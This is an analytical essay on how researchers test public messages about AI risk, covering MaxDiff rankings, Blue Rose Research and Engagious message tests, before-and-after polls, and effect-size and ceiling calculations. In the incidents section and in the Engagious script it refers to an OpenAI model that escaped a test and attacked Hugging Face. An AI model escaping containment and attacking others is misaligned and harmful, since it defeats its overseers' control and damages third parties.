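No published experiment appears to compare a bare warning of an AI catastrophe with a step-by-step scenario of the same catastrophe. Psychology gives reasons to expect people to judge the scenario more likely than the bare warning, even though its added details make it less likely.

Take the claim that an AI system will cause a national blackout this decade. Suppose the chance is 4%. A more detailed claim is that an AI system will cause the blackout by stealing an engineer's password. If a quarter of the possible AI blackouts would happen that way, the chance of the detailed version is

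0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 1%.

Each detail added to a scenario multiplies its probability by a number no greater than one, so it can never make the scenario more likely. A scenario with five steps, each 70% likely given the steps before it, has about a 17% chance of happening in full.

Readers don't usually judge a claim by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. They may judge it by how easily they can picture it and how well its parts fit together. Adding a stolen password to a claim that a computer program could turn off the lights may therefore make the claim seem more likely, because the password explains how it could happen. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for rating a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone.

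Some increases in perceived risk are justified, though, because readers can learn something from a scenario. A reader who can't think of any way for AI to cause a blackout might put the chance at 0.5%. If she then learns about the stolen password and thinks that route alone has a 1% chance of causing one, she should raise her overall estimate for AI blackouts to at least 1%.

An experiment therefore has to ask each person about both the specific scenario and the general danger. If one group puts the chance of a password-driven blackout at 2% and another group, which read only the bare warning, puts the chance of any AI blackout at 1%, the first group may have learned about a route that the second overlooked. It is certain that someone has made a mistake only when the same person rates the specific scenario as more likely than the general danger. Asking the two questions side by side will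 prompt some people to make their answers consistent, so the experiment would probably undercount the mistake.

Detail can also make a warning less persuasive than a bare one, because a reader who finds one step ridiculous may dismiss the whole danger, even though it could come about in many other ways. This seems especially likely for extinction, where a full scenario needs many steps and few readers have the expertise to judge them. Researchers could check for this by asking people which step they found least believable, and by using several scenarios so that the result does not depend on one weak one.

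### Real incidents

A real incident avoids some of these problems because nobody has to estimate whether it will happen. No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of citing one. The Engagious dial tests replaced warnings from AI executives with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, but this changed the messenger, the argument and the amount of detail all at once.

Someone who wants to test an incident message needs at least three versions. The invented texts below use the same attack.

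| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Possibility | An AI system could escape a test and attack a company. |
| Incident | An OpenAI model escaped a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. |
| Detailed incident | The same sentence, followed by an account of how the model got out and what it did next. |

The difference in responses between the first two versions is mainly the effect of learning that the attack really happened, although the second also names the companies. The difference between the second and third is the effect of detail. To keep the reading time equal, the researcher can add neutral facts about Hugging Face's business to the second version.

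Many readers will already have heard about a prominent attack, and the first version may remind them of the real event, which would shrink the difference between the first two groups. Before participants read a text, the researcher should ask whether they know about the attack, mixing this question with others about different news stories. A less famous incident would be new to more people, but it might also be less serious.

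The outcome questions should again measure worry about the incident separately from worry about the general danger. A reader may become very worried about AI systems breaking into companies but no more worried about extinction, because she sees the attack as an expensive crime that engineers eventually stopped. If detail has an effect of 0.08 SD, which would be consistent with Ward's result, comparing the short and detailed descriptions of the incident requires about 2,450 people per version.

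## Ranking campaign messages against one another

Comparing two versions of a single text can take thousands of people, and a campaign may have 18 drafts to choose from. A cheaper method, maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), ranks messages by having respondents repeatedly pick the most and least compelling from a small set. One such ranking in late 2025 put jobs and children at the top and existential risk at the bottom.

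### How MaxDiff works

The ranking comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public to demand AI regulation. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, using 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Every respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages.

A respondent therefore saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, counting repeats. Each message appeared 60/18, or about 3.3, times per respondent and about 3,540 times in all. The simplest score for a message is

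(times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown.

If the invented message "AI could take the job you trained for" appeared 3,540 times and got 1,200 best picks and 670 worst picks, its score would be (1,200 − 670)/3,540, or 0.15. Scores run from −1, for a message that everyone always picks as worst, to +1. If people picked at random, each message would get about 885 picks of each kind and score about zero.

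### The results by theme

| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, with the least variation among its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | More worst picks than best picks |
| Mental health | More worst picks than best picks, largely because of one message |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

The mental health message that did badly was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two averaged zero, so its score must have been three times the theme's average (−0.30 if the theme averaged −0.10, for example). A campaigner who saw only the theme scores might have dropped mental health as a theme because of this one message.

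The same caution applies to existential risk. With about 3,540 appearances, the margin of error on one message's score is 0.02 to 0.04, depending on how consistently each person answers. But that margin applies only to the sentences tested. Three other sentences about extinction might have scored differently, and surveying more people about the same three would not reveal that. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than how a message presents it, which is hard to establish with three messages per theme.

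Their abstract also calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The sample probably included only about 120 people of that age, so that group's ranking is uncertain too.

### Why some messages have to lose

Respondents pick one best and one worst message in each question. With 1,063 people answering 15 questions each, there are 15,945 best picks and 15,945 worst picks, so the difference across all the messages is zero. If every message appears equally often, the 18 scores also add up to zero. Unless all the messages tie, some must score below zero, even if every one of them would alarm the public.

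The table shows three invented situations. The numbers are the true effects of three messages on worry, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with reading nothing.

| Situation | Jobs message | Weapons message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three raise worry | +9 | +8 | +7 |
| Only the jobs message raises worry | +3 | 0 | −1 |
| All three backfire | −1 | −3 | −5 |

In all three situations, if people always choose the message that worries them more, the jobs message wins every comparison and the extinction message loses every one. The MaxDiff scores are therefore identical, even though a campaign could use any of the messages in the first situation and should use none in the last.

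A message's score also depends on the messages it is ranked against. If the researchers had replaced the six messages about jobs and children with six about spreadsheet software, the same extinction messages would probably have scored much higher.

In Trippenbach and colleagues' study, Americans found these three extinction messages less compelling than most of the other 15. The researchers conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public," but without a control group they can't tell whether the messages had any effect. Hoes and Gilardi did have a control group, and their extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, though this doesn't show that the headlines would get people to act.

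An average score can also hide a minority who favor a message. Suppose people pick one message as best 30% of the time and as worst 45% of the time, for a score of −0.15. They pick another as best 15% of the time and as worst 15% of the time, for a score of zero. MaxDiff ranks the second message higher, but the first has twice as many best picks. A campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers might do better with the first, while one that needs to avoid annoying voters should choose the second.

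### Compelling messages and messages that prompt action

Trippenbach and colleagues describe the choice respondents made in two ways. They say they wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But in their methods, they say respondents picked the messages they found most and least compelling. Someone can find a message about losing her job very compelling and respond by taking an evening course, and the researchers' focus groups suggest that many people would do that. Even if respondents were asked about action, their answers would only be predictions of which message would move them.

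A randomized trial in the UK gives some support to the low ranking of extinction, which came last again in a different country and with a different method. Social Change Lab, a research organization that studies social movements, ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults and measured their willingness to act after reading about different AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, reports scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for jobs, 38 for relationships and 14 for extinction.

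The two rankings disagree about jobs, however, and the American one had no environmental theme, so it may have left out the strongest message. A top score of exactly 100 also suggests that the index measures each harm relative to the most successful one. In that case, extinction's score of 14 doesn't show whether reading about it made people more willing to act than reading nothing. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines everyone, whatever they had read.

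The trial is too small to reliably rank harms whose effects differ only slightly. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal by Social Change Lab, proposes eight conditions. If the final trial kept that number, each condition had about 430 people, and the trial could reliably detect a difference between two conditions only if it was at least about 0.19 SD.

### Does the ranking favor near dangers?

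According to Trippenbach and colleagues, people respond most to what feels concrete and immediate in their own lives. Several of their results don't fit this well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health, even though far more people have experienced inequality or mental illness than an attack with such weapons. The researchers suggest that the state of global security raised the score. That is plausible, but it would mean that current events affect people's responses as well as nearness.

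The therapist message did badly even though it describes a present harm in the first person. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although most have retired. People without children ranked the messages about children second. Respondents in these two groups may have been thinking of grandchildren, nieces or nephews, or may care about what happens to other people.

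The themes also differ in severity, familiarity and believability, so a ranking of themes can't isolate the effect of nearness. A researcher could instead write nine pairs of messages that differ only in the date. But each respondent sees nearly all the messages over 15 questions, and someone who has read the same forecast once dated 2028 and once dated 2050 will guess what the survey is about.

If half the respondents see the near versions and the other half see the distant versions, both halves also need to rank some messages in common. Otherwise the near versions' scores will add up to zero in one half and the distant versions' scores will add up to zero in the other, however much more compelling the near versions are. One half could rank nine near messages alongside nine fixed messages on other subjects, and the other half could rank the nine distant versions alongside the same fixed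 messages. If nearness makes a message more compelling, the near versions will beat the fixed messages more often than the distant versions do.

### The case for MaxDiff

The usual alternative to MaxDiff is to ask people to rate each message, but many people give high ratings to everything. MaxDiff forces them to choose between messages, which also removes the problem of some people rating more generously than others.

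*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes blocking states from regulating AI. Respondents rated statements by public figures without being told who had made them. Among voters nationally, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI should cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. For the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed.

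Ratings like these show that opinion on Andreessen's statement is evenly split, which a MaxDiff ranking could not show. But raters can agree that engineers should have morals without giving anything up, so the Pope's statement might do much worse if people had to choose between it and a warning about their jobs.

MaxDiff also gets a lot of information from each respondent. If someone picks A as best and D as worst from a set of four, the researcher learns that A beats B, C and D, and that B and C beat D. That is five of the six possible comparisons, with only B against C unknown. Over 15 questions, each person provides 75 comparisons. With 1,063 people, the survey produced nearly 80,000, or about 520 for each pair of messages.

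A randomized experiment with 18 messages and a control group would have had only 56 people in each arm, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 SD or more. Most AI messages in other experiments had far smaller effects. A sensible campaign would use MaxDiff to cut 18 drafts to three, then test those against a control. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD in that test would take about 1,570 people in each of the four arms.

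MaxDiff resembles a campaign's choice among several drafts when a leaflet has room for only one. The person who gets the leaflet sees a single message and may throw it away, so MaxDiff resembles their experience much less. An episode of the podcast Cross Tabs raises this objection to both MaxDiff and randomized message tests. The newsletter Weekend Reading similarly criticizes the assumption that a message that wins in a survey will win in the real world. These objections don't support choosing a different message, but they are reasons to try the winner in a real mailing before spending most of the budget on it.

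### Blue Rose Research's tests

Blue Rose Research concludes, in the deck that pools its video experiments, that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The videos date from January 2025 to March 2026.

Even if the firm randomly assigned viewers within each experiment, the comparison between topics isn't randomized. The AI videos may have had better scripts or more popular presenters. They may also have been newer, and viewers may have tired of the other topics. To isolate the effect of the topic, the firm would need videos about AI and about something else with the same presenters and structure.

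A second deck, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced with the climate coalition America Is All In, gives figures for individual messages. The messages are meant for candidates for governor, so "support" presumably means support for the Democrat. Each message's percentile appears to be its rank among all the messages the firm had tested.

| Message | Change in support (percentage points) | Percentile |
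|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make important decisions about health care, jobs and legal rights | +1.9 | 95th |
| Protect people from AI scams and deepfakes | +1.7 | 92nd |
| Require consent and payment when AI uses artists' work | +1.3 | 69th |
| Put children's safety first | +1.3 | 68th |
| Stand up to Trump and the billionaires building data centers | +0.6 | 30th |
| Oppose data centers that push costs onto local communities | +0.6 | 28th |
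| Use AI to prepare for extreme weather | +0.4 | 20th |

In these estimates, unlike in MaxDiff scores, zero means the message had no effect. All seven estimates are positive, so even the weakest message may have helped a little. In a MaxDiff test of the same seven messages, some would have scored below zero.

The differences between messages are tiny, though, and the deck contains no margins of error for them. On a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, reliably detecting a 1.9-point effect requires about 10,900 people in each of two groups. Showing that the first message beats the one about children requires about 109,000 in each. Adjusting for people's past votes could greatly reduce these numbers, but the exact order of the top four still deserves little weight.

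Blue Rose Research describes the weaker messages as focusing on extreme weather or on abstract ideas such as fairness and corruption. Yet the two weak messages about data centers mention utility bills, air pollution and costs to local communities, while the strongest message is about the principle that a human should be accountable. If anything, these results count against the idea that messages about local and concrete harms always work best. A popular position can also make a weak message. In the firm's polling, 52% of Americans did not support building data centers close to where people live, but opposing them gained a candidate only 0.6 points.

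The same deck also gives relative scores for concerns about data centers. Higher utility costs scored 64%, which means that this concern won 64% of its random matchups with other concerns, not that 64% of Americans considered it the most serious. Such scores should average 50%, but all 11 listed concerns scored higher, so the firm probably left out the weaker ones.

### ITIF's objections

ITIF's most serious objection is to the sample script in the first deck, which claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF says this has no credible empirical basis and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation." A false claim doesn't invalidate the measurement of the video's effect on viewers, but it makes the result much less useful to an honest campaigner, because a video with a defensible figure might have had a smaller effect.

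ITIF also objects to forced choices. One question asked whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or helping those companies innovate, even if they eliminate American jobs. Helping workers got 58%. ITIF is right that people might reject the choice, for example because they think innovation will also help workers.

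Others later overstated this result. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, wrote in *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* that 58% of voters agree that helping displaced workers should be the government's "top priority." The question offered only two priorities, so the result doesn't show that voters rank helping displaced workers above health care, crime or anything else the question left out.

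Other objections are weaker. ITIF says the poll primed people with talk of a rigged economy before measuring their views. But in December 2025 Blue Rose Research asked whether America is rigged, and it asked the AI questions in separate surveys in January and March 2026. The phrase about using technology to "further stack the deck" comes from the firm's commentary, and nothing in its slides suggests that respondents read it.

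ITIF also accuses the firm of burying its most balanced finding, that 44% of Americans were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic. But ITIF chose the more favorable of two similar questions on the same slide. On the other, about AI's long-term impact on society, only 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic.

Both organizations have an interest in the argument. Blue Rose's results help Democrats choose what to say, and a finding that messages about AI win votes makes its research more valuable to them. ITIF favors faster productivity growth, which it argues necessarily means technology will eliminate some jobs, and wants the government to help displaced workers find new ones. A campaign against AI job losses would make those policies harder to pass.

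### Starting with present harms

Some campaigners want to use near dangers to introduce distant ones. Engagious recommends a script in four steps:

1. Current problems, such as job losses, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with the attack on Hugging Face as the example.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or take control, or AI itself threatens humanity.
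4. Specific government measures, such as safety tests, incident reports and an off switch.

Before it started, the firm expected this order to work because it thought talking about problems people already recognize would earn their trust, which the script could then use to bring up catastrophic risk. In July, conservatives still didn't find the catastrophic part convincing. The script worked better in August, when it included the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

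Engagious doesn't report testing a different order, so it's unclear whether opening with present problems helped. Opening with the Hugging Face story might have worked just as well. Starting with data centers and children may even have drawn some attention away from catastrophic risk.

Dial readings don't solve this problem. A participant who turns her dial up at the Hugging Face story has already heard several minutes of other arguments, and nobody can tell how she would have reacted without them. In the discussion afterwards, participants also hear one another. If one of them mentions *Terminator*, several may start talking about films. Ten people in a room therefore provide less independent evidence than ten people who answer a survey alone.

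Focus groups are much better than surveys at showing why a message fails. In July, the argument that AI makes people dumber did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. A survey would have shown a low score but not the reason. The firm replaced that argument with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which did better. Conservatives were also more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Researchers can use comments like these to write better messages and survey questions.

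Testing the order would take three randomly assigned groups. One would read about present problems and then a catastrophe, another would read the same paragraphs in reverse, and a third would read only about the catastrophe. If the first group were more worried about catastrophe than the third, reading about present problems would have increased their worry. If it were also more worried than the second, the order would matter too. Participants should answer alone, before any discussion. Detecting differences of 0.10 SD would take about 4,700 people.

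## Judging whether a measured effect matters

Some of the most impressive figures for AI risk messages come from studies without a control group, so a reader has to work out how much of the change the message caused.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Noah Wilson compared four ways of explaining AI risk to the public by having 100 Americans each read one text, which took about three minutes. The first text reported experts' fears, the second explained how an AI could pursue its goals too literally, the third compared humanity to an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and the fourth told a story about gradual loss of control. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risk, and about 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

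Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who by his account had listened to him talk about AI risk for months. They alone can't explain the result, because even if all 20 said they were more concerned, so did 59 of the other 80 (74%).

The bigger problem is that Wilson asked people to report their own change of mind. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock 2021) showed that people often answer such questions by giving their current opinion instead of how it changed. For example, when asked about a sexual harassment accusation against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. But when Graham and Coppock randomly varied who read about the accusation, Democrats' support was nearly the same in both groups, presumably because few would have voted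 for him anyway. Republicans' support was about 2 points lower on a seven-point scale among those who read about it. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects a few errors in the article, none of which affects its conclusions.

When a survey asks whether a message changed people's concern about AI, someone who has feared AI for years may tick "more concerned" just to say that she is concerned. In Graham and Coppock's experiments, asking people for their current opinion first reduced the share reporting any change by about 10 percentage points. Graham and Coppock recommend also asking people what they would have thought without the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a test of this method with a question about a new COVID variant, in which 17% came out as more concerned, compared with 39% when people were asked about the change directly. A control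 group is still better, because people can be wrong about what they would have thought.

Wilson also reported a "moderate" effect on concern, with a Cohen's f of 0.23. In this analysis, f measures how much the results of the four texts differed from one another, so it would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same amount, however large. With four groups of 25, chance alone typically produces an f of about 0.18 when the texts work equally well, and the f for regulation was 0.18. Neither set of differences was significant (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation), so the loss-of-control story may have had the highest average on both questions by chance.

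### Asking before and after

Researchers can ask the same question before and after a message instead of relying on people to report how much their views changed. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered an anonymous poll both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

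The median makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. They chose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares counted as 50% and 70%. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers in order, so it can jump 20 points when a few people move up one range.

The audience was also unusual because 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 people who took the first poll was 4.4 points instead of 6.4. It could be even lower if some of them left because the talk annoyed them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may also have felt social pressure to report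 a higher risk.

The conclusion that such events mainly persuade newcomers is less secure than it looks. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. But the poll asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when people who remained unconvinced might say they had already known the subject well.

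The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of extinction risks, used a less self-selected audience. In April 2023, it surveyed 350 Americans on Prolific before and after they read or watched one of seven news items about AI, with 50 people per item. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, according to its *AI X-risk in the news*. *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, also from the Observatory, reports that the share who said yes to a government-imposed pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a pause by the companies themselves rose from 24% to 39%.

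A news item about human extinction probably did raise concern, but some people may have given a higher second answer because they thought the researchers expected it. Mummolo and Peterson found little sign of such behavior in randomized experiments, but people who answer the same question twice within minutes can see how much their answer has changed. A control group that answered before and after reading an unrelated article would show how much this matters. If concern rose by 0.4 points in the control group and 1.5 points in the group that read the news item, the news item's real effect would be about 1.1 points.

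The Observatory also suggested that items from trusted outlets work better, because The Economist and CNN raised concern most and Fox News least. With 50 people per item, this ranking could easily be luck. If individual changes had an SD of 2 points, seven equally effective items would typically show a gap of about 0.8 points between the highest and lowest average changes, and the actual gap was 0.8. On another question, about the likelihood of extinction, the Fox News video had about as large an effect as the item from The Economist.

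Results from 2023 may not hold today, because many people have now heard warnings that were new to most in 2023. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans in April 2023 to name three likely causes of human extinction, 12% mentioned AI. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that this share had nearly tripled by the latest survey.

### Converting SDs into percentage points

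An effect in standard deviations is easier to judge as a number of people. For a yes-or-no question, the SD depends only on the share p who say yes:

SD = √(p × (1 − p)).

If 60% of respondents support a policy, the standard deviation (SD) is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, or 49 percentage points. An effect of 0.10 SD would then raise support by about 5 points, from 60% to 65%.

Researchers often measure support on a scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support" instead. An effect of 0.10 SD on that scale adds fewer supporters, because someone who moves from "strongly oppose" to "somewhat oppose" raises the average without becoming a supporter. The last column of the table assumes that the opinions behind the answers follow a bell curve.

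| Share who support the policy | Rise from 0.10 SD on a yes-or-no question | Rise from 0.10 SD on a scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 60% | 4.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 68% | 4.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 86% | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |

How much a 5-point effect matters depends on how many people see the message and how long the effect lasts. If a campaign reaches one voter in ten, and the message works as well in the campaign as in the survey, national support rises by half a point. If half the effect fades before the vote, a quarter of a point remains. A gain of that size may be worth paying for in a close referendum, but it is unlikely to change a legislator's mind about a bill that most voters already support.

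### Ceilings

Many AI policies are already so popular that any message could add little support. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, covered in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, according to El Balad's news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

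In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of respondents wanted to pause work on powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, 47% wanted to slow it down, 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed it up. The table shows what share of people would hold each view if a message persuaded a quarter of those who don't yet hold it.

| View | Share who hold it now | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should pause work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | 17.5 points |
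| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 8.0 points |
| A bipartisan government agency should regulate AI | 74% | 6.5 points |
| AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards | 86% | 3.5 points |

The message is equally persuasive in every row, but its measured effect is five times larger for a pause than for safety standards. In practice the gap could be wider, because the 14% who don't already support safety standards may be particularly hard to persuade.

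Ceiling effects can also make a message seem to work better on one party. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. If a message persuaded a tenth of the remaining people in each party, agreement would rise by 2.0 percentage points among Democrats and 4.2 among Republicans. A campaigner might wrongly conclude that the message appealed especially to Republicans.

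Researchers can leave more room for an effect to show by asking about policies that divide people, or by counting only the strongest answers. At the Harvard event, overall agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority could rise by at most 7 points and rose by 3, while strong agreement rose by 12, from 73% to 85%. Reporting the share who gave each answer also helps. If a message moved a tenth of the public from wanting slower development to wanting a pause, the combined share who wanted either would stay at 77%, but the separate shares would show the change.

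### Reading a result of no effect

An effect can miss statistical significance because it is tiny or because the study measured it imprecisely. A confidence interval helps to tell the two apart. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points between the spring and summer of 2026 (95% interval −2.1 to 7.2). The rise isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a rise of 7 points as well as with no change, so they don't show that opinion stood still. Over the same period, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose by 11.8 points (6.9 to 16.6), so the survey was large enough to detect a big shift. These surveys weren't experiments, but the interval from an experiment can be read the same way.

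A researcher needs an equivalence test to claim that an effect is too small to matter. She first states the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points in either direction. If the 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and 5, she can conclude that the true effect is smaller than 5 points. The interval is 90% because the test combines two tests at the 5% level, one for each limit. For the Annenberg question, the 90% interval runs from about −1.4 to 6.4, so the survey can't rule out a change of 5 points but could rule out one of 7.

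A researcher testing whether an effect is too small to matter has to choose the limit before seeing the data, or she can pick one wide enough to pass the test. A campaigner might set it by working out how many people a message must persuade to justify its cost. With limits of ±0.10 SD, an experiment needs about 1,710 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero. Menon and Zhang's finding of no effect on policy preferences would pass only if their pooled estimate was within about 0.02 SD of zero, assuming groups of equal size.

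Very large studies, by contrast, can detect effects too small to matter. An effect of 1 point with an interval from 0.5 to 1.5 is statistically significant, but it also passes an equivalence test with a limit of 5 points, because the whole interval is within that limit.

### Testing many outcomes

The more outcomes an experiment measures, the more likely at least one will be significant by chance. Holm's method is a common correction. Suppose an experiment measures worry, the expected arrival date of powerful AI, support for four policies and willingness to sign a petition. The researcher puts the seven p-values in order and compares the smallest with 0.05/7 (0.0071), the next with 0.05/6 (0.0083), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. If the two smallest are 0.004 and 0.009, only the first counts as significant. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The experiment needs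 about 60% more people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the strictest threshold than a test at 0.05 would.

Researchers can reduce the number of tests by averaging the four policy questions into one index, as long as they decide to do this in advance. The average also contains less random noise than a single question. But if a message raises support for slowing automation and lowers support for a basic income, the index may not change, so readers should also look at the separate questions.

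### Why worried people may not back a policy

Even a large increase in worry may not change people's opinions of a policy. They may already agree with it, doubt that it would work, distrust the government that would run it, or care more about other issues.

People can favor action on AI without worrying much, as some participants in the first Engagious dial tests did. They may favor it because they believe AI is dangerous. In a survey of about 5,600 US adults in early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that 56% worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects. Yet average agreement that AI poses significant danger was 1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3.

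Others fear AI but doubt that its development should be stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,051 adults, most of whom worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Very few wanted to stop AI development altogether, because most thought the country needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China. They also hoped for medical breakthroughs. A frightening message gives these people no reason to think China would stop too.

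Distrust can lower or raise support for regulating AI, depending on whom people distrust. In an AP-NORC poll covered in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party was better placed to deal with it. Someone who thinks the government is incompetent may not want it to write the rules. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a reason to want someone else in charge.

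In a poll that the magazine The Argument ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. This is the clearest evidence that people put other issues first. Jain also reports that 25% of voters believed in the danger but did not rank the issue. If that figure uses the same definitions, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares rough, but expecting extinction seems to have had little connection with treating AI as a priority.

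Ranking AI risk low can be rational even for a voter who fears extinction. If she can name only two issues, she may choose the cost of living and health care because she thinks politicians can do something about them. She may also support strict AI laws but vote on other issues. A low ranking therefore explains weak political pressure better than it explains weak support in a survey.

None of the AI experiments seems to have randomly varied trust in government or how well a proposed policy would work. Participants in the Engagious focus groups raised doubts about competent enforcement, but the groups could not show whether those doubts stopped a message from working. Hoes and Gilardi had people rank AI harms against one another, which doesn't show how AI ranks against inflation or crime. Ceilings are easier to check, because the control group's answers show how much further a message could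 move opinion. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, 64% of the control group already wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic statement still raised the share. The As-If Machine's uneven effects on policy attitudes may reflect how settled people's opinions were, but Ashkinaze and colleagues did not randomly vary how settled they were. Menon and Zhang's null result on policy is compatible with all four explanations.

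An experiment could directly test whether doubt that the remedy would work limits a warning's effect. It would randomly assign whether people read a warning about AI and, separately, whether they read that a similar safety rule had worked in aviation. If the warning raised support only among people who also read about aviation, doubt about the remedy was probably the obstacle.

### Actions and later opinions

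Few of the AI studies recorded what people did or questioned them again later. Battiston and colleagues tried both, but they couldn't link signatures to experimental groups, and their follow-up was small. Social Change Lab's trial also counted real signatures. The Existential Risk Observatory asked only how likely people were to vote in a referendum on a pause. Neither Wilson nor Kestin and Soares questioned people again. Repeated interviews are practical, though. The Annenberg Public Policy Center kept 93% of its spring respondents for its summer survey, and their answers about AI's expected impact on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two surveys. If answers in an experiment were equally stable, adjusting for the earlier ones would let a researcher measure an effect four months later with about 41% fewer people.
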